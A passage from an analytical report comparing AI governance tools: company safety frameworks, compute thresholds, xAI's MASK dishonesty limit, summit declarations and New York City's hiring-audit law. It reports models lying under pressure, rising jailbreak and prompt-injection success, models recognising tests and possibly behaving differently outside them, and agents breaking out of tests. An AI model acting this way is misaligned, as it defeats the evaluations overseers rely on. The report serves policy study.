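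Outside review could make up for some of this, but version 3.0 requires it only when a model can compress two years of AI progress into one and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. Its decision on whether a model has reached the threshold for automated research, the kind of decision that Mowshowitz disputed in November 2026, can therefore also determine whether an independent expert has to see the full report. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework" until stronger outside reviewers exist, and that it could do more to help create them.

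Anthropic has continued to revise its thresholds. By July 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4 of its safety framework, and Anthropic had published marked-up copies of all four revisions since version 3.0. It has been less open with a separate document written to meet its legal duties. That document's changelog says Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in June 2026 and again in July. Anthropic had withdrawn the earlier versions by the time Zhu tried to compare them, so readers could learn that the threshold had changed twice but not what it had been before.

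## Compute and benchmark thresholds

Google DeepMind dropped its "2x" anchor and xAI its limit on dishonesty, but the numbers in AI laws have lasted longer. The best known are thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications and additions, used to train a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations as one that may pose "systemic risk", and requires the developer to evaluate it. California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

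### Why laws count operations

A developer has to choose a model's size and the amount of training text before training starts, so it can estimate the compute long before anyone can test the finished model. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), laws use compute mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance, though imperfectly. There is also little room to dispute whether a model's compute exceeds a threshold, whereas experts can disagree over whether the model would help a terrorist.

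The usual estimate is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

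$$6\times(4\times10^{11})\times(1.5\times10^{13})=3.6\times10^{25}$$

operations. This is 3.6 times the EU's line and 36% of California's, so the developer has the extra European duties but not the Californian ones. Small errors make no difference here. The estimate would have to be more than three times too high for the model to fall below the EU's line.

Hardware records provide a second check. If the developer used 16,000 chips that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, training would have taken about 65 days, so a claim that it took two weeks would be false. Outsiders can do the first calculation only if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training text. Otherwise an overseer needs company records. For the many newer models that use only some of their parameters for each token, $N$ should count only those.

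### How the same total can mean more danger

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the simplest way to get more ability from less compute. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters learns from 5 trillion tokens written by the model above. Training it takes $9\times10^{23}$ operations, a fortieth of its teacher's total and about a tenth of the EU's threshold. The smaller model probably won't match its teacher at everything, but it may come close on the skills the text demonstrates. xAI (2026), in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, describes security measures against rivals who copy its models' reasoning in this way. It cites work on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that distillation quickly reproduces advanced abilities with far less computing power. xAI has a commercial reason to prevent copying, but someone who wanted a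 dangerous ability could use the same method.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success, counts toward both the EU and California thresholds. The EU counts cumulative training compute, and California's definition expressly includes reinforcement learning. But an operation used this way may add more ability than one used to train on text, so a threshold based on older models may be too high for newer ones. Total compute is also harder to predict, because the model has to generate its own attempts and the $6ND$ formula leaves out the compute this takes.

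SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives an example of how much later training can add. (SpaceXAI is a name under which xAI now does business.) Grok 4.6 belongs to the same "1.5T-scale" family as Grok 4.5, but had longer supplemental training, with reinforcement learning on coding and office work. Its score rose from 15.7% to 26.0% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of hard command-line tasks, and from 54.0% to 65.9% on DeepSWE, which tests long software projects. SpaceXAI changed several parts of the training at once, so the gains can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

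Longer reasoning at run time can raise a model's scores without adding to its training compute. On EEBench, a test of circuit design, Grok 4.6 scored 53% at a lower setting of thinking effort and 60% at a higher one. Grok 4.5 had scored 50.9% at the lower setting, so raising the effort added more than three times as many points as replacing the model. The same increase in effort added only 1.1 points on DeepSWE and 0.6 on a test of computer-aided design.

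These examples fit a wider trend described in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including longer reasoning, although more compute in initial training still helps. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) likewise credits that model's progress to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning. Compute is therefore still a guide to danger, but a worse one than when most of a model's ability came from initial training.

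### Compute as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this, but argue that the threshold only determines which models must be examined. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls this function an "initial filter". A city might likewise inspect only kitchens that serve more than 200 meals a day, because a mistake there would make more people ill. The meal count alone would not justify closing a large kitchen or certifying a small one as clean.

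*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* takes the same position. It calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk", less closely tied to risk than a model's capabilities, which are also an imperfect proxy. It therefore opposes using compute to decide directly whether a risk is acceptable. It praises the EU AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, for using compute mainly as a filter.

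The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do an unnecessary assessment, but a dangerous model below it may get no assessment at all. Distillation and longer reasoning mostly cause the second kind of error. In the EU, the European Commission can also use other evidence to classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. This is only a partial remedy because the Commission must first notice the model, and the threshold was supposed to identify such models.

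Compute thresholds are fairly good evidence that governments choose instruments because they are easy to check. The evidence is weaker for the EU's rules as a whole, because a model that crosses the threshold must be tested, and testing is much harder to administer than counting compute. How much the threshold achieves depends on the quality of those tests.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Most companies do not base the decision to release a model on a single test score. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and the startup Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks much more than most other companies with safety frameworks. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because understanding of the risks is still developing.

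xAI (2025) published its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August 2025. In the December version, xAI (2025) set a condition for deployment that a model's dishonesty rate must be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 questions. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie:

1. A prompt puts the model under pressure, for example by casting it as the press officer of a company with a faulty product.
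2. Separate prompts ask it neutrally whether the product is faulty.
3. A grader compares the answers.

The model counts as lying if its neutral answers agree with one another and its answer under pressure explicitly contradicts them. The main strength of this design is that it doesn't count honest mistakes. The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the total number of questions, including those on which the model has no consistent belief and so can't count as lying. A model that had consistent beliefs on 800 of 1,000 questions and lied on 400 of them would have a dishonesty rate of 40% and pass, even though it lied on half of the questions where it could have.

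The limit was lenient even for 2025. *The MASK Benchmark*, a post by the test's creators, reported that models lied between 20% and 60% of the time under pressure, so a limit of 50% excluded only the worst models. Telling a model to always be honest improved its honesty by about 12%. A developer can therefore move a borderline score by changing the model's standing instructions, without retraining it.

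| Model | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | MASK | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

xAI released a model that failed to meet the limit. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the August framework, reported a rate of 71.9%. xAI wrote that this raised no serious concerns because the model was for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes xAI for never directly acknowledging that it broke its own rule. It also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and questions whether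 a rule about losing control of AI should exempt coding agents. The August framework had said only that xAI "may utilize" its thresholds, which perhaps left room for the release.

Other models were close to the limit. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* puts Grok 4 Fast below the limit with reasoning on and above it with reasoning off. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists rates of 49% and 46% for Grok 4.1, both worse than Grok 4's. With 1,000 questions, chance alone makes such a figure uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so a score of 49% cannot show that the underlying rate is below 50%.

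A pass also leaves most of the danger untested. MASK counts a trivial lie and a catastrophic one equally, and it tests what a model states, not what it does with access to a computer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports much better honesty than Grok 4's, so a rule based only on honesty would have recorded an improvement. But the model carried out 30% of the malicious tasks in a benchmark called AgentHarm, compared with 14% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, and the success rate of prompt injections in another test rose from 5% to 33%.

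xAI's December framework had a second limit that was closer to the mechanism of risk. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 questions from an internal set about restricted biology and chemistry. Even here, the result depends on the conditions. Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions in an ordinary test and 20% when the test added prompt injections. The framework did not specify which of these conditions the limit covered.

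The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither limit. xAI now says it will develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after reviewing "risk tiers", but the document gives no numbers for these tiers. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The new rule covers more of the causal chain because it applies during development as well as at release, but outsiders have less to check. The EU's code of practice requires risk tiers to be measurable, and xAI may have given the AI Office figures that it did not publish.

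SpaceXAI's August card reports that Grok 4.6 is below the framework's safety thresholds for hazardous knowledge and that it scored 67.4% on a virology test. Human experts scored about 22% on the same test in xAI's earlier comparisons. The thresholds might still be reasonable, since answering questions is not the same as making a weapon, but readers can no longer tell how far below them the model is. Dropping the MASK limit was a smaller loss, because xAI had already released a model that failed it.

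### What the scores measure

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined many models' scores on ordinary tests into a single measure of general capability, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed it. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one without having done any safety work. The models in that study are now obsolete, but the criticism influenced MASK, a benchmark that Ren and others built in 2025 to separate honesty from accuracy. They found that more capable models were more accurate but not necessarily more honest.

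MASK also has a validity problem, because a model playing a press officer may be acting, and the person who gave it the role may know that. SpaceXAI's revised version, MASK-Rectified, therefore does not count answers in which the model is obviously role-playing. This is reasonable, but it also removes some answers that could mislead a member of the public who never saw the instructions. The measured lying rate fell from 27% for Grok 4.20 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but both the models and the scoring changed, so the fall does not mean that lying became forty times rarer.

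Different tests of the same property can also give conflicting results. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the share of standard jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, but on StrongREJECT, another set of jailbreak tests, the share rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. A regulator's verdict would depend on which test the rule used, as it would with the two versions of Anthropic's virology test.

Some tests stop being useful because models get nearly everything right, a problem called saturation. WMDP-Bio asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Grok 4 scored 87% on it in 2025, well above the human baseline of 61%, and Grok 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6 all scored 90% or 91% in 2026. Over part of that period, scores on interpreting figures from biology papers rose from 29% to 66%, so the models' biological skills were improving even though their WMDP-Bio scores barely changed.

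Companies can also make mistakes in running and reporting tests. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that its earlier refusal tests had used only the English prompts, although the set covered six languages. Its cards also give two different scores for Grok 4 on the virology test, 60% in November 2025 and 55% in April 2026. The April card says Grok 4.20 does worse than the human baseline on a test of genetic cloning, but the card's table lists 67% for the model and 60% for humans. The same sentence had appeared in the November card with a different model name, and it was true of that model. xAI seems to have reused the old text to describe the new result, which understated what the model could do.

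Models' ability to recognise tests is a harder problem, because it can make even a well-designed and accurately reported test misleading. Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment. In 9% of cases in xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 said that it might be in a test. xAI acknowledges that the model could also have recognised tests without saying so.

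### Failures too rare for a test

Even a perfectly realistic test has trouble with rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 runs, at random, and a developer tests it 1,000 times, the number of questions in MASK. The chance of seeing no failure is

$$(1-0.00001)^{1000}\approx 99\%$$

The developer will almost certainly report a perfect result. If customers then run the model a million times, they should expect about ten failures, and the chance that they see none is less than 1 in 20,000.

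| Test runs | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

If a model completes $n$ runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 1,000 runs, this is 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, since 3,000 rude replies would be far less serious than 3,000 deleted hospital databases.

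More runs help only if failures occur as often in testing as in use. A model that misbehaves only when it detects no sign of testing could pass any number of tests. Attackers also break this assumption, because they search for inputs that cause failures. At the 0.04% success rate of the standard jailbreaks against Grok 4.6, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker could then reuse or share the method, which would make a failure that was rare in testing common in use.

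| Risk | Can a clean test rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Frequent failures in ordinary use | Yes, if the test resembles that use |
| A dangerous ability | Largely, if skilled testers tried hard to bring it out and the model did not hold back |
| Rare, random failures | Only with a very large number of runs |
| Failures that attackers search for | No, though it can show that known attacks fail |
| Failures that occur only outside tests | No, however many runs it includes |

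Evidence that a model has a dangerous capability is much more conclusive than evidence that it lacks one. One working exploit proves that a model can write one, but a thousand failed attempts may mean only that the testers used the wrong prompts. A benchmark threshold is therefore more useful for triggering safeguards than for declaring a model safe.

To catch rare failures, developers also need to monitor models in actual use. Anthropic found workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of outputs when it monitored internal use. A test of 1,000 runs would miss a failure that rare at least nine times out of ten.

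## Summit declarations

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The statement from the French summit contained no thresholds. By then, companies were writing their own under separate commitments they had made at Seoul.

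Declarations are among the easiest instruments to administer, but their coverage depends almost entirely on what the signatories do next.

### Five texts in three years

The table compares texts from four summits with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which a smaller group of governments and companies signed in November 2026. None of the five created an international body to check whether signatories keep their promises.

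| Text | Risks named | Duties with a date | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Meet again in 2024 | All 28 countries present, including the US and China, and the EU |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | Threshold proposals before the French summit (an aim) | 27 countries and the EU, but not China |
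| Paris, February 2025 | Mainly threats to reliable information | None beyond further meetings | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Security and trust, as one of seven themes | None | 91 countries and organisations, including the US and China |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, misalignment, loss of control | None | Six governments and ten companies on the first day, but not the US or China |

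The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the first of the texts, contains the starkest warning, of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but almost no duties. Its signatories resolved to study the risks together and develop policies suited to their own countries. At Seoul, ministers described severe risks precisely enough that someone could test for them. These included a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement.

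The Paris statement of February 2025 was mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and the public interest. Signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but the risk they promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on the integrity of information. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives the number of signatories. Krishnamurthy's *India, China, over 50 other countries sign declaration* reported that the summit sidelined discussion of AI risks. Britain refused to sign partly because it thought the text did not address global governance and national security enough, so governments that didn't sign did not necessarily want less governance.

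The New Delhi summit won back the support of the US and Britain with a broad, nonbinding declaration. *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists themes such as economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources alongside secure and trusted systems. Endorsements later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Fortune (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

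### What the Paris Call asks for

The Paris Call addresses more of the causal chain than the earlier texts. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would help readers compare different companies' tests, a comparison that is difficult with system cards.

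Other clauses are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can comply by continuing as before. They only "acknowledge" the danger that people will remove the safeguards from openly released models. The signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" in sharing news of serious incidents. They promise strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, but this adds little in countries where the authorities have not set or recognised any.

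The published versions of the Paris call differ on whether to include verification. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list, but no version assigns anyone to do it, so the addition creates no duty.

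Google, Meta and the US did not sign President Macron's Paris Call, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The same article reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

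### Whether attention to severe risk faded

Judging by the wording of these texts, attention to severe risk rose from Bletchley to Seoul, fell sharply at Paris in 2025, stayed low at New Delhi and rose again in the Paris Call. This is a weak time series because it has only five points and each host chose the subject. Britain called a "safety" summit, France an "action" summit and India an "impact" summit. A government could have cared as much about biological weapons in New Delhi as it did in Seoul but had fewer opportunities to say so.

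The two Paris texts are a slightly better comparison, because Macron hosted both meetings. But the 2025 statement had to be acceptable to more than 60 signatories, while only those willing to accept the 2026 text needed to sign it. By then, AI companies had also disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. The comparison cannot show which of these factors explains the differences between the texts.

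The size of the group seems to have mattered at Bletchley too. Alongside the main declaration, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, joined leading AI companies in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on testing models. Governments that disagree about much else can all sign a warning, but they may object to a plan that gives particular people access to particular models.

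Counting speeches at the United Nations avoids the problem of changing hosts. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. Attention has risen greatly, but the concerns may just as easily have been about jobs or disinformation as about loss of control.

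### What outlasted the texts

The best evidence that summits change practice is the institutions that appeared around them. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute just before Bletchley, building on a taskforce it had created earlier in 2023. The US announced its own institute at the summit (Privacy Laws & Business, *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*, 2023). The Bletchley Declaration mentions neither institute and calls only for "relevant public sector capability", so the summit probably mattered more as an occasion for announcements than for what its declaration required. The Seoul leaders' text had a clearer effect. It stated an ambition to build an international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November.

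All three have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security and less on bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Its new remit put more weight on American competitiveness and the study of foreign systems, but still included tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. These changes narrowed the institutes' work, but not obviously in the areas most relevant to severe risk. The British institute was still testing frontier models in 2026, including Claude Mythos 5.

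The Seoul leaders also proposed the "exchange or joint creation of evaluations", and the institutes have done this. In the network's first joint exercise, in late 2024, institutes from different countries tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change its results. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages. The British and American institutes also jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Such testing is much closer to the mechanism of risk than a declaration is, because the testers examine what a model does. But the institutes depended on companies for access and had no power to stop a release.

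The *International AI Safety Report* also began at Bletchley, where governments backed a shared scientific assessment of the risks. Seoul's ministers welcomed an interim version and looked forward to the final one before the French summit. It came out on time in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026. The ministers' statement had set the same target date for the threshold proposals, but governments adopted none at the summit. Scientists could finish a report without any government accepting a limit on its own companies, but agreeing on thresholds would have required governments to settle what was too dangerous, and probably what they would do about it.

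This contrast offers only limited support for the claim that governments favour instruments that are easy to produce and check, because the thresholds were also scientifically harder to set. The ministers said they needed more data on some of the risks.

The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres announced the appointment of its 40 experts. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. This warning closely resembles the one governments signed at Bletchley.

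### How well governments keep other promises

AI declarations are too new for a long record of compliance, but researchers at the University of Toronto have scored promises from G7 and G20 summits for many years. They pick out specific commitments from each communiqué and look for what each member did before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The researchers convert an average score $s$ to a percentage with

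$$\text{compliance}=\frac{s+1}{2}\times100\%$$

The long-run averages are roughly 75% for the G7 and 70% for the G20. These figures make compliance look better than it is. A country that fully keeps half its promises and partly keeps the rest averages 0.5, which converts to 75%. A country that makes only partial progress on every promise gets 50%.

The scores also measure action, not results, and like the scores for the White House commitments, they don't show what would have happened without the promise. The researchers can score only commitments that are specific enough to check, so the average leaves out much of the vaguer language in a communiqué. It's fair to conclude that governments often do at least part of what they specifically promise, even when nobody can punish them for failing. This is a reason for AI summits to write specific promises, because a promise of "exploring whether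 a cooperation mechanism would help" would earn full marks if governments only held a meeting.

Legally binding agreements do not have a clearly better record. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 judged to be of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked, but those on other subjects, such as human rights, the environment and security, mostly did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make those other treaties more effective.

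The review undermines the idea that turning a declaration into a treaty is the decisive step, since a binding text that nobody enforces may achieve little more than a voluntary one. It does not show that a treaty on AI would fail, because the studies were mostly observational and countries may write treaties about the problems that are hardest to solve. The review also found that successful treaties worked through persuasion and changing norms rather than through slower legal processes. This favours declarations, because a summit can persuade people too.

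### Foundation or substitute

Supporters of declarations argue that governments can't write binding rules until they agree on what the rules are for. The ozone treaties are a good precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to cooperate and do research, but set no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later, along with restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. On this view, the Bletchley summit identified the danger, the Seoul summit described it in testable terms, and the institutes are developing the tests that a binding agreement would need. The Paris Call builds on the Seoul company commitments and the institutes' network.

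The opposing argument is that a signature lets leaders claim progress without giving anything up, which reduces the pressure for anything stronger. The repetition between texts fits this argument. At Seoul, ministers recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of dangerous models. Two and a half years later, the Paris Call asks companies to support independent evaluation where appropriate. Ozone diplomacy moved faster from calls for research to the Montreal Protocol taking effect.

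But slow progress does not show that declarations caused the delay. The governments that signed them might have passed no rules anyway. The European Union signed at both Bletchley and Seoul while completing its AI Act, so declarations did not replace law there. The US signed the same two texts and still has no comparable federal law, but a general dislike of regulation explains this at least as well as the declarations do. Showing that declarations replaced laws would require better evidence, such as a government that dropped a planned law and cited a declaration as the reason.

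The next test is a proposal from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told the Security Council the next day that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology.

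On paper, this adds two things that most of the earlier texts lacked: independent oversight and a deadline for something more than a meeting. It does not yet include a penalty. Macron suggested one at the same summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted a condition of sale that would let buyers cut off a model in an emergency. Both ideas resemble the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, and they could give even small countries some leverage over companies based elsewhere. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the one-year deadline.

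## New York City's bias audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 addresses a much smaller problem than the summit declarations, but violators can be fined. Employers that use software to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, must have the software audited for bias every year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law to require such audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, and the state published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025.

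A hiring tool can favour some groups over others, perhaps because it learned from a company's past decisions. An employer who relies on the tool's scores then rejects people whom a fair process would have kept. The audit can detect the tool's bias, but the employer's decisions change only if someone acts on the result.

### What employers must do

The law applies to jobs based at least part-time in a New York City office, to remote jobs attached to such an office, and to employment agencies in the city. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the agency that enforces the law, it covers screening at any stage, not just the final decision. An employer has three duties:

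- **Audit.** An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The city does not approve auditors, and employers can choose and pay their own, which gives an auditor a reason to please them.
- **Posting.** The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit, including the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group.
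- **Notice.** The employer must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, which have no duties under the law. The company that must obtain the audit therefore usually cannot repair the tool itself.

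### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it by comparing each group with the group that the tool selects most often:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Suppose a tool selects 100 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women. The selection rates are 25% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is $0.20/0.25=0.80$. The auditor calculates the same ratio for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

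A ratio of 0.80 is the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, may suspect a problem if the ratio is lower. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can post a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may be breaking the laws against discrimination.

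The ratio counts only people who applied. Suppose another 200 women would have applied if a recruiting program had not shown the job mostly to men. If we count all 500 women, their selection rate is 12% and the ratio is 0.48, but the audit still reports 0.80. The law does not cover the recruiting program, because it excludes tools that search banks of CVs or invite people to apply.

The ratio also does not show whether the tool can identify good workers. A lottery would score close to 1, even though it picks candidates at random, regardless of whether they can do the job.

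The required calculations also leave out age and disability. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Wright and colleagues describe this as the first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias. The audit that New York requires could have missed the problem.

Other weaknesses come from the data:

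- An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues examined, this removed 20% of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups.
- Several employers may pool their data. If one employer selects 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, its ratio is 0.50. Pooled with employers that select 270 of 900 men and 270 of 900 women, it can rely on an audit that reports 0.95.
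- The city sets no standard for statistical significance. With the 400 men and 300 women above, an unbiased tool would produce a gap at least as large, in one direction or the other, about 12% of the time.

The ratio still has some use despite these gaps. A very low ratio from a large sample is a good reason to investigate a tool, and many employers might never have calculated the ratio without the law.

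### What 155 students found

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students look for audits and notices as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
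| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see any notices sent after applying.

It would be easy to report these results as 95% of employers breaking the law. Wright and colleagues refuse to do this, because a missing document has at least seven possible explanations, with different legal consequences:

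| Why the students found nothing | Did the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no hiring tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to post it | Yes, if it is using a covered tool |
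| It sends notices by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the posting must be clear and conspicuous |

They call this lack of public knowledge "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply, but they don't know how many employers the law covers, so they cannot calculate a rate of compliance or violation. A zero in the White House scores was also ambiguous, but this law does require publication, and outsiders don't know whether the requirement applies to a given employer.

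The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

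Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hide bad results, but employers have a clear reason to. If the city counts one violation per day, a violation that lasts all year costs an employer at most $547,500 in city fines. Publishing a poor ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes this liability problem.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

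Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does at least one of the following:

1. relies on the tool's output alone
2. gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
3. uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement

The law covers an employer that gives a biased tool's score a weight of 51% and an interview 49%. A second employer that leases the same tool but reverses the weights needs no audit, as long as it never uses the score to overrule its interviewers. Its applicants face almost the same bias. They cannot learn the weights, and the law gives them no procedure for challenging the employer's decision that it is exempt. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the employer's discretion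 over that decision "unfettered".

Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. One employer in the study complied but posted its audit beneath a long disclaimer saying that its tool fell outside the law.

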